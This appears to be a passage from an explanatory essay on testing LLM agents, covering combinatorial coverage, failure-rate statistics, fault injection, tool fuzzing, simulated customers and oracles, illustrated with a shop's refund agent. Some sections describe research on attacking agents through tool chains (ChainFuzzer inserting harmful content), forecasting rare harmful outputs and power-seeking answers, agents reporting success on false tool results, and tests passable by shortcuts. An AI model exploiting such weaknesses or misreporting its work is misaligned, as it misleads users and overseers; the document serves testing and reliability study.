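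### Whether a few factors cause most failures

The evidence for t-way testing comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied in a variety of domains. One medical device, described in Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, failed when its altitude was set to 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught this fault, which testing either condition alone would have missed.

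Later work supports the pattern. *Our Research Program*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. LogiGear Magazine cites studies in which testing pairs of variables could find between 50% and 97% of faults, and says that testing triples found roughly 90% in each of four studies.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that if each fault can be triggered by n or fewer factors, testing all combinations of n factors is effectively exhaustive. This assumes that each factor has only a few possible values and that the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Much of a harness's configuration meets the first condition, but a customer's message does not. An agent that keeps its earlier steps in its context will often violate the second.

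Some evidence suggests that small combinations can also predict how learned models behave. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) altered images and sentences in several ways at once, for example by blurring and rescaling a picture, and measured how often models still classified them correctly. From tests with one or two alterations, they predicted average accuracy under three or four with an error below 7%. This supports the idea for models that make one decision about one input, but it is weaker evidence about agents, which make many interdependent decisions. A small error in average accuracy can also hide a rare, serious failure.

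The tester also has to think of the right factors. The café's failure needs only two conditions, a customer with more than 20 orders and a recent order for the item. A suite that covers every pair of settings would include this case if the tester had listed "number of orders" and "age of the order" as factors. If the tester varied only the agent's components, no value of t would guarantee that the suite included it.

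### Covering the order of steps

The number of cases grows quickly when order matters. For three alterations at six levels each, Arif and colleagues count 216 combinations if order does not matter and 916 if it does.

Testers can extend the method for settings to the order of tool calls by treating each position in a run as a factor. A subtask with exactly five calls and four possible tools for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. Sixteen well-chosen sequences cover every pair of tools in every pair of positions. With scripted replies, a tester can make the harness run exactly those 16 and check, for example, whether it allows a refund before the agent has read the policy.

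This works for faults that depend on two steps, but a model's errors can depend on far more of the history. In self-conditioning, for example, a model does worse the more errors its context contains. Tests that covered every pair or triple of turns would not necessarily produce enough errors in one run to reproduce this effect. Models that reasoned first did not show it, so the assumption that few steps matter may be safer for them. No comparable collection of failure reports yet shows how many earlier steps a typical agent failure depends on.

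### When a covered branch works only sometimes

Unlike a deterministic program, an agent given the same input can take a branch correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose the shop tests each of its 18 structural items once, and each goes wrong in 2% of runs, independently of the others. The probability that all 18 tests pass is 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 70%, in which case the suite would show full coverage and no failures even though every item is faulty.

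Coverage can also change from one run of the suite to the next. Suppose each of the airline's 13 test messages makes the agents use the intended link in 80% of runs. A single run of the suite would then have a 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5% chance of full coverage. A tester who kept the best of several attempts could record all 13 items as covered, and the next release might then appear to have lost coverage even if the code had not changed.

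A useful coverage report for an agent gives the number of runs that exercised each item and how many of those runs were correct. A refund link counts as covered whether it has one correct run out of one or 490 out of 500, but only the second record shows the developer that refunds sometimes go wrong.

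## What repeated runs can establish about failure rates

If 490 of 500 runs handle a refund correctly, the observed failure rate is 2%. The true failure rate is the combined probability of every path on which the refund goes wrong. A tester can estimate it without knowing those paths or how many there are, because each run follows one of them with that probability. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the observed rate over n runs typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 2% and n = 500, that is 0.6 percentage points.

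The formula contains the number of runs but not the number of paths, so the 500 runs are as informative about an agent with 1.6 × 10³¹ paths as about one with a thousand. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. Sampling only estimates how often the agent is wrong on the kinds of request the tester sampled, so it cannot show that the agent is always right, as testing every path could.

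### The rule of three

Suppose the agent completes n runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each run, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use the same formula for flight software that handles a stream of inputs. To find an upper bound on p, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

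(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without failing. The table applies the rule to an agent used a million times a day and assumes each run costs three cents, as in Bhardwaj's experiments.

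| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Failures a day at that rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | $9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | $90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | $900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 | $90,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 | $90 million |

Three cents a run is cheap for an agent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000, and the shop could still have 100 failures a day.

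The 30,000 runs are enough only if none of them fails. With one failure, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 47,000 runs to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the cause of the failure, the earlier clean runs no longer count in full, because they tested a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without failure.

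The rule also assumes that the oracle notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

Developers often want to know whether a change has made the agent worse. Suppose the agent succeeded in 90% of runs before the change. The developers want a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is unchanged.

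If the old rate is known to be exactly 90%, only the new version needs testing. Over n runs, its observed success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1)/√n = 0.3/√n if nothing has changed and √(0.8 × 0.2)/√n = 0.4/√n after the fall. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester sets the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To catch 90% of real falls, the line also has to be 1.282 standard deviations above 80%. Both distances have to fit into the gap of 0.1:

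1.645 × 0.3/√n + 1.282 × 0.4/√n = 0.1

This gives √n ≈ 10.06 and n ≈ 101, with the alarm line at about 85%.

If the old rate is itself an estimate, chance affects both sides of the comparison. Bhardwaj's formula for two versions gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/0.1² ≈ 214 runs of each version.

Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 8,000 runs if the original rate is already known, and about 16,000 runs of each version if it isn't. Detecting a rise in a rare failure from 1 in 10,000 runs to 2 in 10,000 would take about 257,000 runs of each version.

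A suite with many scenarios also produces more false alarms. With 50 scenarios and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. Bhardwaj applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of scenarios grows. If only one of the 50 has become worse, its result must be significant at the 0.1% level instead of the 5% level, which raises the number of runs needed from 214 to about 478.

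### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A conventional test passes or fails, but a few runs may not justify either verdict. Bhardwaj's framework AgentAssay therefore adds a third verdict, inconclusive. It computes a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

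Suppose the shop requires a success rate of 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its test runs. After 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval is 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. After 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval is 83% to 94%, and the result is still inconclusive. After 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent passes.

When AgentAssay controls releases, a fail blocks the new version and an inconclusive result goes to a person. At 50 runs, an inconclusive result would be unsurprising for an agent whose true rate is 80%, so treating it as "no problem found" would be a mistake.

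### Stopping early

The tester can save runs by checking the evidence after each one. AgentAssay does this with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The test keeps a running score that compares how well success rates of 80% and 90% fit the results so far. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118 and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.693. With the same error rates as before, testing stops with a pass when the score reaches ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25, and with a fail when it reaches ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89.

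Twenty successes in a row are therefore enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. The test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 101 when the tester fixes the number in advance. (Bhardwaj prints 52 and 34 for these two cases, but the paper's formulas give 54 for both.) If the true success rate is near 85%, the test takes about 80 runs on average, and sometimes more than 101.

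The stopping limits account for repeated checking. A tester who instead applied an ordinary 5% test after every run and stopped at the first alarm would raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which cut the average cost of a check by 78%, from 28.7 to 6.4 cents. This was close to the best possible case, because the agents passed every run in all three scenarios. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the expected saving is about half.

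### Comparing behaviour instead of success

A pass or fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run. AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. In principle, this can detect when an agent still succeeds but has started to call twice as many tools.

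Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in 86% of comparisons, while success rates detected none. These figures do not show that fingerprints find faults. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no fall to detect. Bhardwaj also did not deliberately make any agent worse, and without a known change, nobody can tell whether a detection was correct. If both sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, the detections were false and should have occurred in about 5% of comparisons. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation.

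### What recorded runs can replace

AgentAssay's largest claimed saving is 100%, from a version that analyses recorded runs instead of starting new ones. A tester can answer some questions this way. Suppose the shop introduces a rule that the agent must read the policy before every refund. Ordinary code can check a million stored runs against the rule without calling the model, and each violation it finds is something the agent did. The tester can also count from the records which tools and links the agent has used.

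Recordings of the old agent cannot show what a changed agent would do. If the shop rewrites the instructions so that the agent asks for a photo of the damage, the old recordings contain no requests for photos and no customers' replies to them. Each recording stops being applicable at the first step where the new agent would act differently.

Bhardwaj concedes this in a theorem stating that comparing a new version with an old one generally requires runs of the new version. The 100% saving therefore does not apply to testing whether a change has made the agent worse, which is what AgentAssay was built to do.

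Recorded runs can still reduce the number of new runs needed for that comparison. With many thousands of recorded runs, the old version's success rate is known almost exactly, so the tester needs about 101 new runs of the new version and none of the old one, instead of 214 of each. The recorded runs have to come from similar requests, though. If the old version handled its requests in a quiet month and the new one is tested in December, the tester may mistake a difference between customers for a difference between agents.

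### The chance that every run succeeds

An average success rate can make an agent look more reliable than it is for a regular customer. If the agent succeeds on 98% of a café's requests, the chance that it succeeds on 20 in a row is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. At a 90% success rate, the chance is 12%. Researchers use pass^k for the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. Pass@k rises with k and suits tasks where someone can pick out the right answer afterwards.

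If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the tester can estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* concludes that the chance of eight users in a row all having a good experience is only 2.2%.

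Estimating pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed, reliably takes many more than ten runs. If the true success rate is 80%, pass^8 is 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%. With ten runs, however, the formula can give only four results: 0% for seven successes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. These estimates average 17% over many experiments, but any single estimate may be far off.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces ThinkingBox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that each agent attempts 20 times. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes exactly the required changes and no incorrect extra ones. Repeated attempts show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, which its average success rate does not. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task would succeed in all 20 attempts on only 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.004% of tasks, while an agent that always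 succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest would do so on 60%, even though both average 60%. A company could rely on the second agent for the tasks it always completes if the company could identify those tasks in advance.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers. A related paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026), tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

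### Runs that share the same conditions

The same arithmetic can show that runs are not independent. Suppose the shop's payment system works on 90% of days, and the agent always succeeds on those days and always fails on the others. Its average success rate is 90%. Because runs on the same day share the same conditions, twenty runs on one randomly chosen day all succeed with probability 90%, rather than the 12% expected if the runs were independent.

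*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states this generally. If runs share some hidden condition ξ and succeed with probability p(ξ), then

pass^k = E[p(ξ)ᵏ] ≥ (E[p(ξ)])ᵏ,

where E is the average over conditions. A large gap between the two sides is a warning that the runs may have something in common. For the rule of three, this means that 30,000 clean runs on one afternoon are strong evidence about that afternoon and weak evidence about other days.

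Earlier runs can also change the conditions for later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the pass^k formula is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run refunds the kettle and nobody resets the payment system, the second run starts with a customer who already has a refund.

### Many runs of a few requests

A tester could reach 30,000 runs by repeating 50 requests 600 times each. If every run succeeds, the agent is very reliable on those 50 requests. But repeating them does not help to find other kinds of request on which the agent always fails. For that purpose the sample size is 50, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50 = 6% on the share of such requests. The bound of 1 in 10,000 holds for the shop only if the tester draws 30,000 requests at random from those that customers send.

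Even then, the bound is an average over all customers. About 3% of the shop's customers have more than 20 orders, as the café did, so a random sample of 30,000 requests would include roughly 900 from such customers. If all 900 succeed, the bound for that group is 1 in 300. The tester can get a tighter bound by sampling the group more heavily and weighting the results by the group's real share of the traffic. Tests chosen to provoke failures are useful for other purposes, but their failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

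Each estimate also goes out of date, for example when customers start asking about a new product, a supplier changes the format of a search result, or the model's provider updates the model. Bhardwaj illustrates the last case with an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced update. About 20 runs a day would be enough to detect a fall that large with 90% probability, with a false alarm about every 20 days. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% would take much longer to detect.

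*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that testers record the model, prompts, tools, memory, checks and recovery rules with every run. When the success rate changes, the developer can see what else changed. Without this record, the shop may not know that its 30,000 clean runs came from an agent it no longer uses.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced the same limit long before language models. Aircraft designers wanted flight software with a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure when running one copy of the software, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

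They allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be given them quickly in testing, which makes testing much faster. A system that makes one decision a month, with each decision taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. The shop's agent is closer to this case than to an aircraft, because a tester can run thousands of copies at once. If a run takes one minute, 1,000 copies can complete 3 million runs in about two days. Cost is then the tighter limit. At three cents a run, the shop could perhaps afford to establish a bound of one in a million, but a bound of one in a billion would cost $90 million.

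Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. If the formula is applied to runs, the shop, with 30,000 clean runs, has only a 30,000/1,030,000 ≈ 3% chance of handling the next million requests without a failure. It would need 9 million clean runs for a 90% chance.

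An observer who already has good reason to expect a low failure rate can reach a stronger conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such reasons and found each limited. A team's earlier successes may not carry over to a new product. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as an agent's retries do. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. A proof could still be useful to the shop where the description is simple. For example, a developer can verify that the payment tool rejects every refund above $100, however many times the agent attempts one.

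Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found their basic message still valid, although faster computers had made much longer tests possible. They argued that with more runs, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to whether the test environment and the oracle can be trusted. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software. The lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

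### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A possible reply is that testers can extrapolate from small risks they can measure to larger ones they have not yet encountered. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request, they measure the probability that the model produces a harmful output, rather than counting how many requests led to one. That probability may be 1 in 1,000 even if no harmful output has appeared. They then use the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

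Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln(−ln Q(n)) often rises linearly with ln n. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest test requests and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%. If Q is the failure probability at each level, −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 3.07 at one in 10,000 and 2.05 at one in 100,000. The last value corresponds to a failure probability of about 13%, which is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 requests, although no request in the test came near that rate.

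Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking answers under different instructions, but only on multiple-choice questions.

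The forecast is accurate enough to be useful as a warning. If it is 13% for the shop, the true value could plausibly be 2% or 60%, and any of these would justify investigating before release. A low forecast is weaker evidence of safety. The experiments covered samples at most 1,000 times larger than the test and drew test and deployment requests from the same source. If a failure needs a condition that affects one customer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests will probably include no such customer, and the ten riskiest requests may then provide no evidence of the failure.

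These probabilities are harder to measure for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent can reach a wrong refund through an enormous number of trajectories, and tool results arrive between the model's outputs, so the tester would have to estimate each request's failure probability by running the agent many times.

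Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. This required at least a million outputs from a model that answered in one step. For the shop, even 1,000 requests with 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs, more than three times the 30,000 that the rule of three requires for a bound of 1 in 10,000. The researchers suggest saving effort by stopping early on requests that look safe. They did not test the method on agents that act over many steps.

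## Searching for failures and judging runs without a known correct answer

When failures are rare, random sampling mostly produces runs in which the agent works. Suppose the shop's refund tool times out after sending the money in one run out of 1,000, and the agent then sends a second refund half the time. A random sample will contain a double refund about once in 2,000 runs. A tester who forces this timeout in every run will see a double refund in about half of them.

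A search steers runs towards likely failures by forcing a rare condition, generating awkward requests or building on failures it has already found. It can show that the agent can fail, but the failure rate during the search is not the rate in ordinary use. The tester can convert one into the other if the frequency of the forced condition is known. For example, if timeouts occur in 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs and the agent fails in half of the runs with a forced timeout, the expected rate of such failures in ordinary use is 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000. The tester can't make this conversion when a program has tried thousands of customer messages and kept the worst, because nobody knows how often customers would write similar messages.

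### Breaking messages and tool results on purpose

Fault injection deliberately introduces an error into a running system to see how the rest of the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one form of it to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in their own live systems, and applies the idea to agents. The harness is a convenient place to inject faults because a few lines of code there can drop, delay, shorten or alter a tool's result before the model reads it. The tester then compares runs of the same task with and without the fault.

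Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, did this to messages between the components of combined agents, using 100 tasks, three models and three ways of connecting the components. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. The table gives the share of failures in which the run carried on with no immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
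| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence for the final decision never arrives | 0% |
| A message misses its deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the component that needs it, but a shortened one can still look complete. Dropping tool results therefore gives test results that are easier to interpret, while shortening them is more likely to reveal failures that nobody would notice in use.

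The tester has to check that each fault took effect. Zhou and colleagues planned 16,200 faults, but 318 never occurred because the run ended too early. The timing of a fault also matters. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, they dropped a result while the agent was still calling tools. The agent received a later table of data in 82 of these runs and completed the task in 74 of them. It failed in the other 28 runs.

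### Shortening the order list

The café's order was missing because a search tool returned only 20 of 34 orders without a warning. Real tools also omit results without a warning. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research databases for more records per page than the databases allow. Six returned fewer records than requested and reported success. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial job search tool that reports success but returns no jobs if the agent asks for "internship", a term the tool does not recognise.

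The tester can inject this fault using any test customer with five orders, rather than one with 34, if the harness removes the fifth order from the search result and the customer asks about it. Suppose the agent denies that the order exists in none of 50 runs with the full list and in 41 of 50 (82%) with the short list. The tester has then reproduced the café's failure with ordinary test data. If the relevant order is on a later page for 3% of real requests, the agent would wrongly deny that it exists in about 0.03 × 82% ≈ 2.5% of requests.

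The model is unlikely to notice by itself that orders are missing. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) altered order lookups in a retail test and measured how unexpected each result was to the small model Qwen3-8B. An error message stood out from the tool's usual format in all 53 tasks. A false payment method didn't stand out from the format, but it clashed with the conversation in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct method was already in the context, and in none of the six where it wasn't. Nothing in the café's context mentions the missing orders, so a list without them would probably look normal.

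A failure under an injected fault shows that a false result spreads through the agent, but not that the agent ignored evidence against it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) suppressed changes to airline bookings while the tool still reported success. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It had seen the unchanged booking before relying on the report in only 17 of these, looked afterwards in 27, and never looked in 57. The developer's remedy depends on whether the agent looked, because an agent that never looks needs a check built into its procedure, while one that has looked and still reports success has misread what it saw.

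The number of possible faults also multiplies. The shop's longest run has 45 tool calls, and dropping, delaying or shortening the result of one call gives 45 × 3 = 135 tests. Faults in two different calls give 8,910 tests, because there are 990 pairs of calls and 9 combinations of faults for each pair. Running each test ten times at three cents a run costs about $40 for the single faults and about $2,700 for the pairs.

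### Fuzzing tools and chains of tools

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or partly random inputs until something breaks. Random characters rarely resemble a customer's request. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, ran a well-known fuzzing program on an agent's tool for several hours and did not get one realistic example. Their own method starts from the tool and works back to the request:

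1. A fuzzer generates inputs in the format the tool expects until one makes the tool fail.
2. A language model writes a user request that should lead the agent to that input.
3. The agent receives the request, and ToolFuzz keeps it if the tool fails again.

For example, a map tool rejected queries of 100 characters or more, a limit that its description did not mention. ToolFuzz found it and wrote a request to locate a long list of addresses.

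ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o wrote requests from the tool's description, found 38 with 28,824 requests. The simpler method produced more failing requests (11,326 against 999), but most repeated the same few errors, so counting distinct errors is more informative than counting failing requests.

Some failures arise only when an agent combines several tools. An agent might search the web for a software fix, download it, save it to a file and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they can run a stranger's code on the user's computer. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched for such chains in 20 popular open-source agents with about 50 tools each. Fifty tools allow 50³ = 125,000 sequences of three calls, so trying them all was impractical.

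ChainFuzzer begins with the tools that can do the most damage, such as those that run commands, and traces backwards through the code to find which other tools could supply their input. This left about 119 tool chains per agent. A language model then writes a request for each chain and repairs it until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. The repairs raised the share of runs that followed the intended chain from 27% to 95%. ChainFuzzer then inserts harmful content at the start of the chain and checks whether it takes effect at the end.

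It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Without the step that finds chains, it confirmed only 63. Searching all 20 agents took 236,000 tool calls and 68 hours. Not knowing how often such weaknesses show up in ordinary use matters less, because an attacker who finds a working request can send it repeatedly.

### Simulated customers

Many failures appear only after several messages, so a single fixed request cannot trigger them. A tester can instead have a second language model play the customer. The tester gives this model a goal and some facts, such as an order number, and it answers the agent's questions. To steer the conversation, the tester can tell the model to give the wrong order number first, or to ask for a replacement after the agent has issued a refund.

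The simulated customer can also make mistakes. If it invents an order number, the tester learns nothing about the agent from its failure to find the order. He et al. used a DeepSeek model at temperature 0 to play airline and retail customers, and injected faults only into tasks that the agent had already solved without a fault. This removes tasks that the customer model makes impossible every time, but not those where it goes wrong occasionally, so the tester still has to read the customer's side of failed runs.

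A simulated customer may also be more patient and precise than a real one, and a single model will probably not reproduce the variety of real customers' messages. A failure rate measured in simulated conversations therefore applies only to simulated customers.

### Testing one suspected weakness again and again

A failed run usually suggests an explanation, which may be wrong or apply only to that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations automatically. A language model reads the failed run and names the error and the condition that seems to trigger it. It then builds new tasks that keep the condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent attempts each task, and another model judges whether the same error recurs.

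For the café, the suspected weakness is that the agent treats an incomplete list as complete. New tasks could test this with a folder of invoices, a calendar of appointments and a list of suppliers, each with its last entries missing. If the agent makes the same mistake in all of them, fixing the order search alone will not be enough.

ProbeAgent needs at least three new tasks to judge whether an error is a general problem with the agent. It classifies the error as general if it recurs in at least two thirds of those tasks, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations of errors, and only 20 described general problems. In 48 cases the error did not recur, in 26 it recurred in too few tasks to count as general, and in 25 there were too few new tasks to judge. A developer who had acted on every plausible explanation would often have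 fixed something that was not a general problem.

These labels do not measure how often the error occurs. With three attempts per task, an error that occurs in 20% of attempts has a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance of appearing at least once in a task. With three tasks, ProbeAgent would label it a habit about 48% of the time and specific to one task about 13% of the time. The number of different failures found is no better a measure, because the search adapts to each agent. Huang and colleagues found 52 groups of failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one harness and 16 in another, but they caution that these counts are not matched comparisons.

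### When many different runs are acceptable

Every search needs an oracle to recognise a failure. A tester can write down the expected answer for a calculator, but Huo and colleagues argue that the same request to an agent can have many acceptable answers, and that which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. The shop's agent can read the policy before or after the order, and can word its message in many ways, so a test that passes only one exact run will reject good runs. Passing any polite message about a refund would be too lenient, because some of those messages will contain false promises.

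Testers can check properties that every correct run must have instead of writing down the right answer. In the shop, a refund must never exceed the price paid, and the agent must not announce a refund that isn't in the payment system. Ordinary code can check both properties on any run, including runs produced by a search.

Dip and colleagues use properties of this kind to check search results. For any search F and extra condition C, the counts must satisfy

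N(F and C) + N(F and not C) = N(F).

If the café has 34 orders and one is for a kettle, the database should count 1 order for a kettle and 33 for other items. A database that ignores the word "kettle" returns 34 for the kettle count, so the two counts don't add up to 34. For lists, the number of records received must equal the total that the database reports. This check would have shown that the café's list of 20 orders was incomplete, if the tool could report a total.

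A wrong result can satisfy every property, as when a search for one word also returns records with related words. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault after finishing their checks, and 53 of 216 results were wrong but passed. An agent that refuses every refund satisfies a property that forbids refunding too much, so the tester also needs properties that require action.

### Comparing runs with each other

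A tester who does not know the right refund may still know that two requests should get the same one. Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken and that a toaster from the same order works well. The refund should be the same whichever item the customer mentions first. Other changes should have a known effect. If the kettle cost $80 instead of $40, a full refund should double.

Because the agent is random, one pair of runs is not enough to show whether the order of the facts affects its decision. If it pays the refund in 90% of runs whichever fact comes first, the two runs in a pair will still disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The tester has to compare the refund rates for the two orders, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 214 runs of each, the same as when comparing two versions of an agent.

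ToolFuzz applies this idea to requests that mean the same thing. For example, an agent found ten results when it searched for a "supermarket" near San Jose but none when it searched for a "grocery store". ToolFuzz reports an error only if the tool calls differ, the results differ and a language model judges the answer implausible. Milev and colleagues checked the 1,156 requests it flagged and found 622 real errors and 534 false alarms. A model that judged the answers without such comparisons flagged 124 requests, of which only 11 were real errors. The agents used GPT-4o models, so the figures for current models probably differ.

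Comparisons cannot reveal an error that the agent makes every time, and neither can repeated runs of one request. For example, the café's agent would deny the order no matter how the owner phrased the request.

### Checking the final state

Many acceptable runs lead to the same result in the outside world. In the broken kettle example, the payment system should contain exactly one new refund, of $40, for the right order, and nothing else should have changed. Ordinary code can check this by comparing the records before and after the run, regardless of the agent's wording or the order of its steps. Huo and colleagues point to recent benchmarks that score agents this way.

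Such a check is hard to write correctly. Huang and colleagues made 1,451 attempts to build a test. Automatic trials rejected 349 because a known solution failed or an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing model then rejected 638 of the rest. In 565 attempts, the reviewer found a shortcut that would pass without the intended work. In 323 the check did not examine what the task required, and in 255 it required something that was not in the instructions.

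A test might check only for the kettle's $40 refund and miss a second refund for the toaster. Comparing all the records avoids this, but the tester must then list every permitted change, including harmless ones such as a new log entry.

### How often model-based judges err

Some requirements, such as a clear and polite explanation, are hard to check with code, so testers often have a language model judge the run. He et al. compared such judges with human labels on 120 runs that contained injected false information. The judges had to decide whether the agent had relied on this information and, if so, at which step it first did.

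| Judge | Verdicts of "relied on it" that were right | Actual cases found | First step located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the run, the tools and the policy | 75% | 56% | 34% |
| Also sees which fact was false and what would refute it | 81% | 83% | 49% |
| AgentRx, a diagnosis method, adapted to use the same information | 82% | 82% | 51% |

The extra information helped the judge find more cases, but the judge also faulted the agent in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had encountered the false information without relying on it. A judge that detects a problem in a run may attribute it to the agent.

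Evidence from outside the run matters more than the judge's instructions. Dip and colleagues had a judge assess counts from faulty databases and blocked any count it rejected. Even so, 70.8% of the agents' final answers were wrong without the extra counts that expose the fault, compared with 6.1% with them.

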